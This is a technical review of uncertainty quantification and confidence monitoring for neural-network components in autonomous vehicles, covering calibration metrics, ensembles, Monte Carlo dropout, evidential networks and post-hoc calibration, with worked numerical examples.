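# Uncertainty quantification for individual learned components in autonomous systems

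## What does it mean for one component to be uncertain?

Uncertainty quantification means giving an estimate a number that indicates how far someone can rely on it. In an autonomous vehicle, the estimate might be the distance to the car ahead, computed from a camera image, or the position of a pipe on the seabed, computed from sonar. These estimates often come from a neural network trained on examples. A network that estimates distance returns one for every image it receives, even images unlike anything in its training data, and nobody can look up the right answer while the vehicle is moving.

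An autonomous vehicle works in a loop. Sensors such as cameras, radar and sonar take measurements, and perception software turns them into a description of the surroundings, for instance an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Planning software chooses a manoeuvre, control software turns that choice into brake pressure or a fin angle, and the vehicle moves, which changes what the sensors measure next. A learned component is any part of this chain whose behaviour comes from training on data. Perception is the obvious place to use one, since engineers have never managed to write rules for what a car looks like in every light, but planners and controllers can be learned too. In an end-to-end design, a single network turns images into steering commands. Errors pass down the chain, so a controller that receives the wrong distance will brake for that distance even when the controller itself works correctly.

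### The braking car and the underwater vehicle

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from the camera image. Another network, trained by trial and error against a reward, uses that distance and the car's speed to set the brake, aiming to stop 1 to 3 metres short. The distance network was trained on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100.

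On test images from the same range of weather, the average error was 0.56 metres. In one run under those conditions, the car started 97.56 metres from the obstacle and stopped 1.98 metres short of it. In another run, the rain setting passed 20 after two seconds, the error of the distance estimate grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the vehicle in front. The simulated rain changed only the images, not the brakes or the road, so the distance estimates alone caused the collision. One simulated episode with a small network is not enough to estimate how often real cars fail in this way. But it shows that a test error measured in light rain may be a poor guide to the error in heavier rain, where the worst error was about twenty times the test average.

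The other recurring example is an underwater vehicle that follows and inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes a version with two sonars and three learned components. One network finds obstacles in the image from the forward-looking sonar and computes their distance and size. Another finds the pipeline in the image from the side-looking sonar and computes the distance to the pipe and the vehicle's heading relative to it. A neural network controller uses these outputs to issue steering commands. In a simulation in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), the vehicle counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds, because the side-looking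 sonar covers that range. The controller acts once every two seconds, compared with twenty times a second for the car.

Engineers can prove such a vehicle safe before it leaves the dock, but only under certain assumptions. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues used a verification tool to check that the vehicle meets its mission requirements, but the perception network was too complex to include in the mathematical model. They assumed instead that the network's readings are accurate to within a fixed error bound, and that the vehicle responds to commands roughly as the model predicts. The proof holds as long as these assumptions do. Murky water can spoil the sonar image and a strong current can spoil the response to the fins, both without warning.

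A monitor is a separate program that runs beside a component and reports how far its output can be trusted. In the braking system studied in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023), the monitor and component share onboard hardware, so giving the monitor more time makes it more accurate but leaves less time for the component. By choosing the settings of both together, Yuhas and Easwaran lowered their measure of risk, which combines the severity of a failure with how often it occurs, by 42.3% for the same use of resources.

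### Where the monitors came from

Control engineers and statisticians were detecting faults in machines long before those machines used neural networks. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that these classical detectors give trustworthy probabilities by design if the noise follows the distribution their formulas assume. No one has such a formula for camera images. When a neural network handles perception, the monitor is usually a black box too, and engineers have to check its probabilities against data.

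This line of work owes much to Assured Autonomy, a programme that DARPA (2017), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in August 2017 with driverless vehicles and drones in mind. The problem, according to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, is that engineers wrote older safety standards mainly for systems with a human in the loop and assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service. The programme proposed "continual assurance", which SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* defines as establishing safety provisionally at design time, then monitoring and re-evaluating it in operation as the system and its environment change. Inside Defense reported that Boeing and Northrop Grumman would provide testbeds, including a modified Cessna.

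Both recurring examples come from this programme, and the pipeline inspection was one of its challenge problems. Both appear in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, the slides of a Vanderbilt University project by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, where the monitors are called "assurance monitors". DARPA also funded the braking experiments of Cai and Koutsoukos and the work of Ruchkin's group. The results of these two groups share a sponsor and rely on simulators, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

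### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A distance estimate might be off by ten metres because the measurement was noisy, the model had learned too little about similar cases, the image was unlike the training data, or the camera was broken. People use the word "uncertainty" for all four, though each calls for a different response.

A component's uncertainty commonly comes from noise or ambiguity in the measurement. For example, a car 90 metres away covers so few pixels that several distances fit the image about equally well. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, and more training data would not remove it. A better camera, several readings taken together, or a wider safety margin would help.

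Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training set holds thousands of saloon cars and three low trailers, the network may misjudge a trailer even in perfect light with a perfect lens. More data about trailers helps reduce this uncertainty.

An out-of-distribution input is one that does not come from the distribution that produced the training data, such as rain at 40 when the training images stopped at 20. Out-of-distribution inputs and epistemic uncertainty often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The rare trailer belongs to the training distribution, yet the network may still get it wrong. In the uneventful run of Cai and Koutsoukos, the monitor's score rose at about five seconds because a speed-limit sign came into view that the monitor's model could not reproduce well, but the car still stopped where it should. In another experiment,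 they tested a self-driving controller on roads with painted lines designed to mislead it. Their monitors flagged all 105 episodes, of which 69 ended in a crash. An alarm about an unfamiliar input is a reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence of an actual error than it might seem.

A broken sensor can pass every check on noise, learning and familiarity. For example, if a camera freezes and keeps sending its last frame, the image is sharp and looks just like the training data, and the network may well have read it correctly, even as the gap to the car ahead closes. Only a comparison over time or with another sensor reveals the fault. Milder damage is harder to classify. In the underwater case, Ruchkin and colleagues note that a blurred sonar image, whether from murky water or sensor noise, can make the detector miss an obstacle, report a nonexistent one, or give a meaningless distance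 reading.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the model as much as on the world. If engineers retrain the distance network on every rain setting up to 100, a downpour is no longer out of distribution. The drops still hide part of the car ahead, so some uncertainty remains, and it is now aleatoric. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the environment in general, describing variable weather as aleatoric in itself but epistemic where engineers have modelled or tested it too little.

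Their survey gives the current classification of uncertainty in cyber-physical systems, machines whose software senses and controls a physical process. They derived 16 categories from 186 studies published between 2015 and 2026, and a study could fall under several. The four questions have rough counterparts among these categories. Noise corresponds to "probabilistic/aleatoric" uncertainty (48 studies) and in part to "observability" (22), which also includes missing measurements and perception errors. What the model has not learned falls under "model uncertainty" (53), unfamiliar inputs under "data/distribution/information" (24), and broken sensors under "fault/failure/reliability" (44). The largest category, with 89 studies, concerns whether the whole system meets its safety goals and specification, rather than any single component.

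These counts describe what researchers in certain fields write about. Khan and colleagues concentrated on software engineering and related venues, one industrial informatics journal supplied 72 of the 186 papers, and their list omits the main machine learning conferences. This is probably part of the reason the figure for unfamiliar inputs is low. The counts don't measure how often each kind of trouble occurs in working vehicles.

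### Confidence, and how to check it

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1, given as the probability that a stated event holds. A confidence of 0.9 attached to a distance can't be tested unless it refers to a specific event, such as "the estimate lies within one metre of the true distance." In the 2021 simulation of the underwater vehicle, one such event was that the vehicle's current position and heading lay in the region for which the safety proof succeeded.

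Write $A$ for the event and $M$ for the monitor's output, which it computes from the measurements so far. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of all the occasions on which the monitor outputs 0.9, the event should hold on about 90%. In symbols, $P(A \mid M = p) = p$ for every value $p$ that the monitor outputs. Three measures summarise how far a monitor falls short of this, and Ruchkin and colleagues define them as follows. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap,

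$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(A \mid M) - M|\,\big].$$

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the worst gap,

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{p}\,|P(A \mid M = p) - p|.$$

The conservative calibration error (CCE) is the worst gap in the direction of overconfidence,

$$\mathrm{CCE} = \max_{p}\,\big[\,p - P(A \mid M = p)\,\big].$$

ECE and MCE were already in wide use, but CCE was new. It was introduced because a missed alarm may lead to the loss of the vehicle, while a false alarm only causes a needless stop. A CCE of zero or less means that the monitor is never overconfident.

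The true probabilities are unknown, so in practice one sorts $N$ recorded outputs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ by their value (Ruchkin's group used ten bins of equal width). For each bin one computes the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_k)$, and the share of cases in which the event occurred, $\mathrm{occ}(B_k)$. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{occ}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\big|,$$

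and the estimates of MCE and CCE are the largest values of $|\mathrm{occ}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)|$ and of $\mathrm{conf}(B_k) - \mathrm{occ}(B_k)$ over the bins.

Two further measures take accuracy into account. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $m_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i - a_i)^2.$$

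AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold moves from 0 to 1. It equals the probability that a random case in which the event held received a higher score than a random case in which it did not, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(m^{+} > m^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(m^{+} = m^{-}).$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

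Now take 200 distance estimates. A monitor gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of these turn out right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 turn out right. The gap is 0.10 in the first group and zero in the second, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200}\times 0.10 + \tfrac{100}{200}\times 0 = 0.05, \qquad \mathrm{CCE} = \max(0.9-0.8,\; 0.6-0.6) = 0.10.$$

To compute AUROC, we pair each of the 140 right estimates with each of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. The right estimate has the higher score in 80 × 40 = 3,200 pairs, and the scores tie in 80 × 20 + 60 × 40 = 4,000. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62.

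It helps to set this monitor beside three others that score the same 200 estimates.

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | MCE | CCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

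The top two rows differ only in CCE. One monitor is overconfident by 0.10 and the other is underconfident by the same amount, a difference that would matter to anyone in the car.

The monitor in the bottom row always outputs 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 200 estimates are right, but it is useless, because its output is the same in drizzle and in a downpour. Whatever threshold the engineers choose, the alarm sounds always or never. Ruchkin and colleagues report accuracy alongside calibration because a monitor can "cheat" in this way. The problem is obvious from the AUROC but barely visible in the Brier score. The Brier score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling the groups apart, plus a constant that depends only on the overall success rate. For the top row that is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210. The credit is small because success rates of 80% and 60% are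 fairly close, so a monitor that doesn't distinguish the groups at all loses little.

The trade-off between calibration on average and avoiding overconfidence also appears in real monitors. In the underwater simulation, Ruchkin and colleagues adjusted the monitor for the vehicle's position and heading in two ways, once with equal weight on both kinds of error and once with a heavier penalty on overconfidence. The heavier penalty lowered CCE from 0.26 to −0.04, so the monitor was no longer overconfident. ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25 because the monitor was now underconfident much of the time. AUROC barely changed, from 0.829 to 0.825. The CCE of 0.26 may be unreliable, since it is an average over 20 random splits of the data with a standard deviation of 0.15. CCE is a maximum over bins, so it can depend on one bin with few samples, and the 3,880 samples came from only 194 runs of the vehicle.

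Even perfect calibration holds only for the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Suppose a monitor assigns 0.9 confidence to 1,000 estimates, 900 made in dry weather and 100 in heavy rain. If 855 of the dry-weather estimates and 45 of the rain estimates are correct, 90% are correct overall and the calibration error is zero. But only 45% of the rain estimates are correct, so over a week of nothing but heavy rain, the same software would have a calibration error of 0.45.

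## How does a neural network estimate the uncertainty of its own output?

A network that classifies camera images already produces numbers that look like confidences. Its last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax converts logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "car", "lorry" and "cyclist" into scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. These scores add up to 1 but aren't necessarily calibrated. During training, the loss falls whenever the correct class gets a higher softmax score, so larger logits keep lowering the loss even after the network classifies almost every training image correctly. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a network's depth and width affect its calibration, as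 do common training techniques. They also describe miscalibration growing worse even as classification error falls.

Softmax scores can also be high for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function. When an input is multiplied by a growing number $t$, a single linear piece describes the network beyond some point, according to a lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023). Each logit then changes linearly with $t$, and the gap between the highest logit and the next usually grows without limit. With two classes and a gap of $0.5t$, the higher softmax score is 0.62 at $t=1$, 0.92 at $t=5$ and 0.993 at $t=10$.

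Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks make high-confidence predictions almost everywhere far from their training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel values have a maximum, so a camera image can't be arbitrarily far from that data. The theorem is a reason to distrust softmax scores on unusual images, but engineers can't use it to predict the score in a particular rainstorm.

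A badly calibrated score may still rank cases usefully. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) let classifiers skip the images with the most uncertain predictions in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary single network did nearly as well on this task as the best methods designed for uncertainty, but clearly worse than an ensemble of networks at detecting images from unrelated collections.

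### Networks that predict their own variance

The braking car's distance network has no softmax, only one number in metres. Engineers can add a second output, so that for each image the network computes an estimate $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. If $y$ is the true distance, the usual loss is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2,$$

which is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, leaving out a constant. Nobody has to label the images with a variance. If the estimate is off by 2 metres, a predicted variance of 0.25 gives a loss of 7.31, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 100 gives 2.32. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Since the network can't foresee the error on each individual image, training pushes $\sigma^2$ towards the average squared error on images of the same kind.

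Networks normally output $u = \log\sigma^2$ so that the variance stays positive. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) uses this form to locate objects around a car, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu-y)^2 e^{-u} + u\big]$ for each coordinate.

This method captures aleatoric uncertainty and takes one forward pass (one run of the network on the input). However, the network learns the variance from the same training data as the estimate. In heavier rain than the training images contain, $\sigma^2$ is as much of an extrapolation as $\mu$, and it can stay small while the error grows. Training also corrects the estimate only slowly once the network assigns a large variance to a difficult image, because the slope of the loss with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$.

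### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, which keeps the network from depending too much on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network $T$ times on the same image, so that each pass gives a slightly different output $\hat y_t$. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, give the mean and variance as

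$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\hat\mu)^2.$$

Monte Carlo dropout has a Bayesian justification. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and Bayesian statistics assigns each setting a probability. Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Monte Carlo dropout treats the weights used in each random pass as a sample from an approximate distribution.

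The spread of the outputs across $T$ passes estimates epistemic uncertainty. A network that also predicts the variance of its output can estimate aleatoric uncertainty too. Engineers train only one network, but they must run it $T$ times, often around ten, on every image.

The size of the spread depends on the dropout rate, which engineers choose. At a rate of zero, there is no spread for any image. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty and that researchers now generally rank it below ensembles on calibration.

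### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks usually give similar answers where the training data closely constrain the output, and different answers elsewhere.

Let member $m$ output the estimate $\mu_m$ and the variance $\sigma_m^2$. To combine $M$ members, imagine picking one at random and then drawing a distance from its normal distribution. The average of such draws is $\bar\mu$, the mean of the estimates. The average of their squares is the mean of $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the total variance:

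$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The total variance is the mean of the predicted variances, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of the predicted means, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five members estimate the distance to a stopped car as 20.0, 20.4, 19.8, 21.0 and 18.8 metres, each with a predicted variance of 0.25. The mean is 20.0 metres, so

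$$\frac{0^2 + 0.4^2 + (-0.2)^2 + 1.0^2 + (-1.2)^2}{5} = \frac{2.64}{5} = 0.528,$$

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = 0.25 + 0.528 = 0.778.$$

The standard deviation is 0.88 metres. A planner that keeps a margin of two standard deviations would allow 1.76 metres, compared with 1.00 metre if it used only the predicted variance. About two thirds of the total variance comes from disagreement between members, so more training data would probably help more here than a better camera. Five members give only a rough estimate of the spread. If we divide by 4 instead of 5, as in the dropout formula above, the standard deviation rises to 0.95 metres.

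Classifiers have a similar decomposition, with entropy in place of variance. Entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose one member gives "car" a probability of 0.95 and "lorry" 0.05, while another gives the reverse. Their average prediction is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69. The average entropy of the members is 0.20, and the remaining 0.49 comes from their disagreement. If both members had output 0.5 and 0.5, the total would again be 0.69, but all of it would count as aleatoric.

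In a 2022 comparison described in *VOLTA* (2026), Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found that ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better overall than Monte Carlo dropout and two related methods. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five forward passes per image, though the passes can run in parallel. Landgraf and colleagues used a version that needs fewer resources, the deep sub-ensemble, in which all members share the early layers and each has its own final layers.

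The members can agree and still be wrong. An error of about 11 metres led to the crash in Cai and Koutsoukos's rain simulation. If we add 11 metres to all five estimates above, the total variance is still 0.778. Members trained on the same dry-weather images may well make the same mistake in the rain.

### Estimates from a single pass

Twenty images a second leave little time for repeated passes. Evidential networks try to get both kinds of uncertainty from one pass by predicting a distribution over the possible answers' probabilities. For classification, the network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" $e_c$ for each of $C$ classes. Landgraf and colleagues give the steps from there:

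$$\alpha_c = e_c + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}.$$

The $\alpha_c$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, and $u$ is the uncertainty due to lack of evidence. With three classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of 1/3 and $u = 1$. With 10 units of evidence for every class, the probabilities are still 1/3, but $u$ falls to 0.09. A softmax output would be the same in both cases. Using $u$, the network can, in principle, distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar but ambiguous one.

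An evidential network that predicts a distance outputs an estimate and three other numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The aleatoric variance is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ and the epistemic variance is $\beta/\big(\nu(\alpha-1)\big)$. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.47$, these are 0.25 and 0.53, nearly the same split as in the ensemble. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) uses evidential outputs in a driving controller and tests the controller in CARLA.

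The training data don't determine this split. If we change $\beta$ to 0.782 and $\nu$ to 1, the variances become 0.39 and 0.39, but the network predicts exactly the same distribution of distances, so both settings fit the data equally well. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2022 proof that networks with different epistemic uncertainties can reach the same training loss. Extra penalty terms can favor one split, but the result then depends on which penalty the engineers choose. In ImageNet tests by Hofman and colleagues, evidential methods did worse than an ordinary network at declining to classify doubtful images and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar ones.

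Distance-aware networks also estimate uncertainty in one pass, using the input's distance from the training data. The network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and engineers constrain its layers so that very different images have features that are far apart. The last layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance $v$ grows with distance from the training examples. For two classes, a common approximation divides the logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$ before computing the confidence, which moves the confidence towards 0.5 far from the training data. For example, a logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 when $v=0$ and 0.77 when $v=25$.

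This variance captures epistemic uncertainty, but it fails if the features omit relevant information. For example, if the features register the shape of a car but barely change with rain, an image taken in a downpour can have features close to those of dry-weather images and receive a small variance.

### Corrections after training

Engineers can also leave the network alone and adjust its scores afterwards on a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

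$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes choosing the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels. With $T=2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the start of this section give probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so the confidence in "car" drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes never changes, so the accuracy stays the same.

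Platt scaling, the older method, scales and shifts a single logit $z$ before converting it to a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$. A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 without this adjustment and 0.67 with $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.3$. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$, extended to many classes. Guo and colleagues found that the single parameter $T$ was enough to calibrate predictions well on most of the datasets they tested.

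Unlike temperature scaling, more flexible corrections can change the predicted labels and make them less accurate. On artificially corrupted street images, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that one calibration method changed 11.1% of the predicted labels and resulted in a segmentation score of 57.7. A method designed to preserve the labels kept the score at 68.2.

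Engineers can correct predicted variances in the same way. If errors on the calibration set are typically 1.5 times the predicted standard deviation, they multiply every variance by 2.25. The ensemble's variance rises from 0.778 to 1.75, and its standard deviation from 0.88 to 1.32 metres.

None of this takes a further pass through the network or adds new information about the image. If the calibration set contains only dry roads, $T$ will suit dry roads, and the same $T$ applies in a storm. Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore let the temperature vary from one detected object to the next. They measure how common the object's features were in training, express this as a standardised density $d$, and use

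$$T_{\text{object}} = T\,\big(1+\gamma\tanh(s\,d)\big),$$

where $s$ is fitted on the calibration set. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the constant $\gamma$ limits the correction. With $T=1.5$ and $\gamma=0.5$, for instance, the temperature always stays between 0.75 and 2.25.

### Pixels, boxes and bad weather

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared many of these methods on data that they shifted increasingly far from the training data. Calibration worsened as the shift grew, and ensembles consistently did better than the other methods. Recent tests on driving data confirm that calibration worsens under shift, but they support ensembles less clearly.

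Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Each pixel has its own softmax, so the methods for classifiers produce an uncertainty value for every pixel. Landgraf and colleagues built a segmentation network on SAM2, a large pretrained vision model, and trained it on 2,875 street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. They tested it on 500 others and on versions of Cityscapes with synthetic rain and fog. They tried Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, a sub-ensemble with ten members, and test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rescaled copies of the image and averages the results.

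| Method | Time per image | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | ECE, fog | Wrong pixels marked uncertain, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59 ms | 0.95% | 5.09% | 3.09% | 76.2% |
| Test-time augmentation | 203 ms | 1.76% | 0.84% | 7.46% | 81.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 656 ms | 1.30% | 5.33% | 5.67% | 80.2% |
| Deep sub-ensemble | 315 ms | 0.65% | 7.07% | 4.82% | 91.7% |
| Evidential network | 73 ms | 4.97% | 12.24% | 14.26% | 51.1% |

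The sub-ensemble had the best calibration in clear weather but was worse than the single network in rain and fog, so choosing a method by its clear-weather results would have led to a bad choice for both conditions. Test-time augmentation was the best in rain and the second worst in fog. Landgraf and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the change in ranking is large.

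The baseline for the last column is about 50%. A pixel counts as uncertain if its entropy is above the median for its image, so a score unrelated to the errors would mark about half of the wrong pixels as uncertain. The evidential network was barely above this baseline. The sub-ensemble was well above it at 91.7%, and it still marked 83.2% of the wrong pixels in rain and 89.5% in fog, even when its confidences were inaccurate.

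*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* also used Cityscapes, with other kinds of image corruption, and found that ensembles improved the segmentation without reliably correcting its calibration.

The running times are for large images processed on a data-centre graphics processor. At 90 km/h, a car travels 16 metres in the 656 milliseconds that Monte Carlo dropout needed. The same delay would fit easily between the underwater vehicle's commands, which are two seconds apart.

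For depth estimation, the network predicts a distance and a variance at every pixel. Neighbouring pixels are affected by the same glare and the same gaps in training, so much of their error is shared and doesn't average out. If 400 pixels cover the car ahead, each with a variance of 0.25 square metres, averaging their distances would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 metres to 0.025 metres only if their errors were independent.

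An object detector needs to estimate its confidence in each object's class and its uncertainty about the object's bounding box. The detectors of Beemelmanns and colleagues predict a variance for the position and size of each three-dimensional box, plus a measure of how precise the orientation estimate is. One detector uses six cameras and the other uses lidar, a laser scanner. Both were trained on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving scenes, and then tested under ten kinds of corruption at three levels of severity.

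The class confidences were scored with a version of expected calibration error that compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object. Without correction, the camera detector's error was 8.6% on normal data and 13.0% on corrupted data. Using a single temperature for all classes lowered these figures only to 7.9% and 12.3%, while Platt scaling with separate parameters for each class lowered them to 4.0% and 8.0%. Also adjusting for feature density made little difference, reducing the error on corrupted data to 7.8%.

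The density adjustment helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. Without correction, the error was 10.1%. Isotonic regression, which maps each confidence to a new value with a fitted step function that never decreases, lowered it to 5.1%, and a density-aware version lowered it to 3.6%.

The testers also checked the calibration of box uncertainty. For each interval that should contain the true position with probability $p$, they counted how often it did, then averaged the gap between that frequency and $p$ over all values of $p$. An overconfident detector scores at worst 50%, when no interval contains the true position. The camera detector's predicted variances scored 4.4%, while an ensemble of six scored 28.9% and Monte Carlo dropout scored 35.9%. Corruption raised the score of the predicted variances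 only slightly, to 5.1%.

This doesn't show that ensembles are poor at estimating position in general. Before combining members, the software had to match boxes that referred to the same object, and it often merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. The ensemble's detection accuracy also fell, from 38.3% to 33.2%. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe computing the ensemble's variance from the spread of the boxes alone. In the example of the five distance estimates, this would give 0.528, leaving out the 0.25.

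### Uncertainty on a racing car

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei et al., 2025) describes an uncertainty-aware classifier installed on a real student racing car that drives between coloured cones. The classifier predicts from a camera image whether the track ahead is straight or bends left or right, with three degrees of sharpness in each direction. It is a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "left-medium or left-hard", without dividing it between them. It classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% (14 fewer images) for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one.

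They also claim better calibration but report no calibration error. Their evidence is that entropy was higher on 268 images with fallen cones or confusing layouts. The car slowed in steps once entropy reached 2.2 and cut the throttle at 2.6. These thresholds must be in bits, because the maximum entropy for seven classes is 2.81 in bits but only 1.95 with the natural logarithm. Four equally likely directions give an entropy of 2 bits, so the car would still keep its full requested speed.

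### Closely spaced vehicles on radar

Two cars side by side can look like one wide car to automotive radar. In *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets*, Kulkarni and Reddy (2026) trained networks on simulated radar data to count the vehicles in a small region (none, one or two) and estimate the direction of each. They compared an ensemble of three networks with an evidential network that used the same early layers.

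Each ensemble member describes a direction $\phi$ with a von Mises distribution, the counterpart of the normal distribution for angles:

$$f(\phi) = \frac{e^{\kappa\cos(\phi-\mu)}}{2\pi I_0(\kappa)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimated direction, $\kappa$ increases with the precision of the estimate, and $I_0(\kappa)$ makes the total probability equal 1. To combine the members, Kulkarni and Reddy treat each estimated direction as an arrow of length 1 and average the arrows. If the average arrow has length $R$, the epistemic standard deviation is $\sqrt{-2\ln R}$ in radians. For estimates of 10°, 12° and 14° this is 1.63°, the same as the ordinary standard deviation. The two differ when angles wrap around, as 359° and 1° do. This radar covers only −90° to +90°, so circular statistics probably have little advantage here.

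The ensemble was more accurate than the evidential network on test data similar to the training data. With two vehicles 5° to 20° apart, 80% of the ensemble's direction estimates were within 5° of the truth, compared with 74% for the evidential network. With one vehicle, the figures were 87% and 68%. The evidential network estimated a standard deviation of around 10° or more for its output. If its errors followed a normal distribution that wide, only about 38% would be below 5°, so the network greatly overestimated its uncertainty.

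Kulkarni and Reddy recommend the ensemble partly because tracking software can use $\kappa$ directly. But their published values of $\kappa$ don't match their standard deviations. For one vehicle they list a $\kappa$ of 56.27 and a standard deviation of 3.84°, but their own formulas give 7.7° for that $\kappa$. The values for the other detected vehicles in the same table differ by the same factor of two. The accuracy figures fit the smaller standard deviations better, which suggests that a tracker using $\kappa$ would give the radar too little weight.

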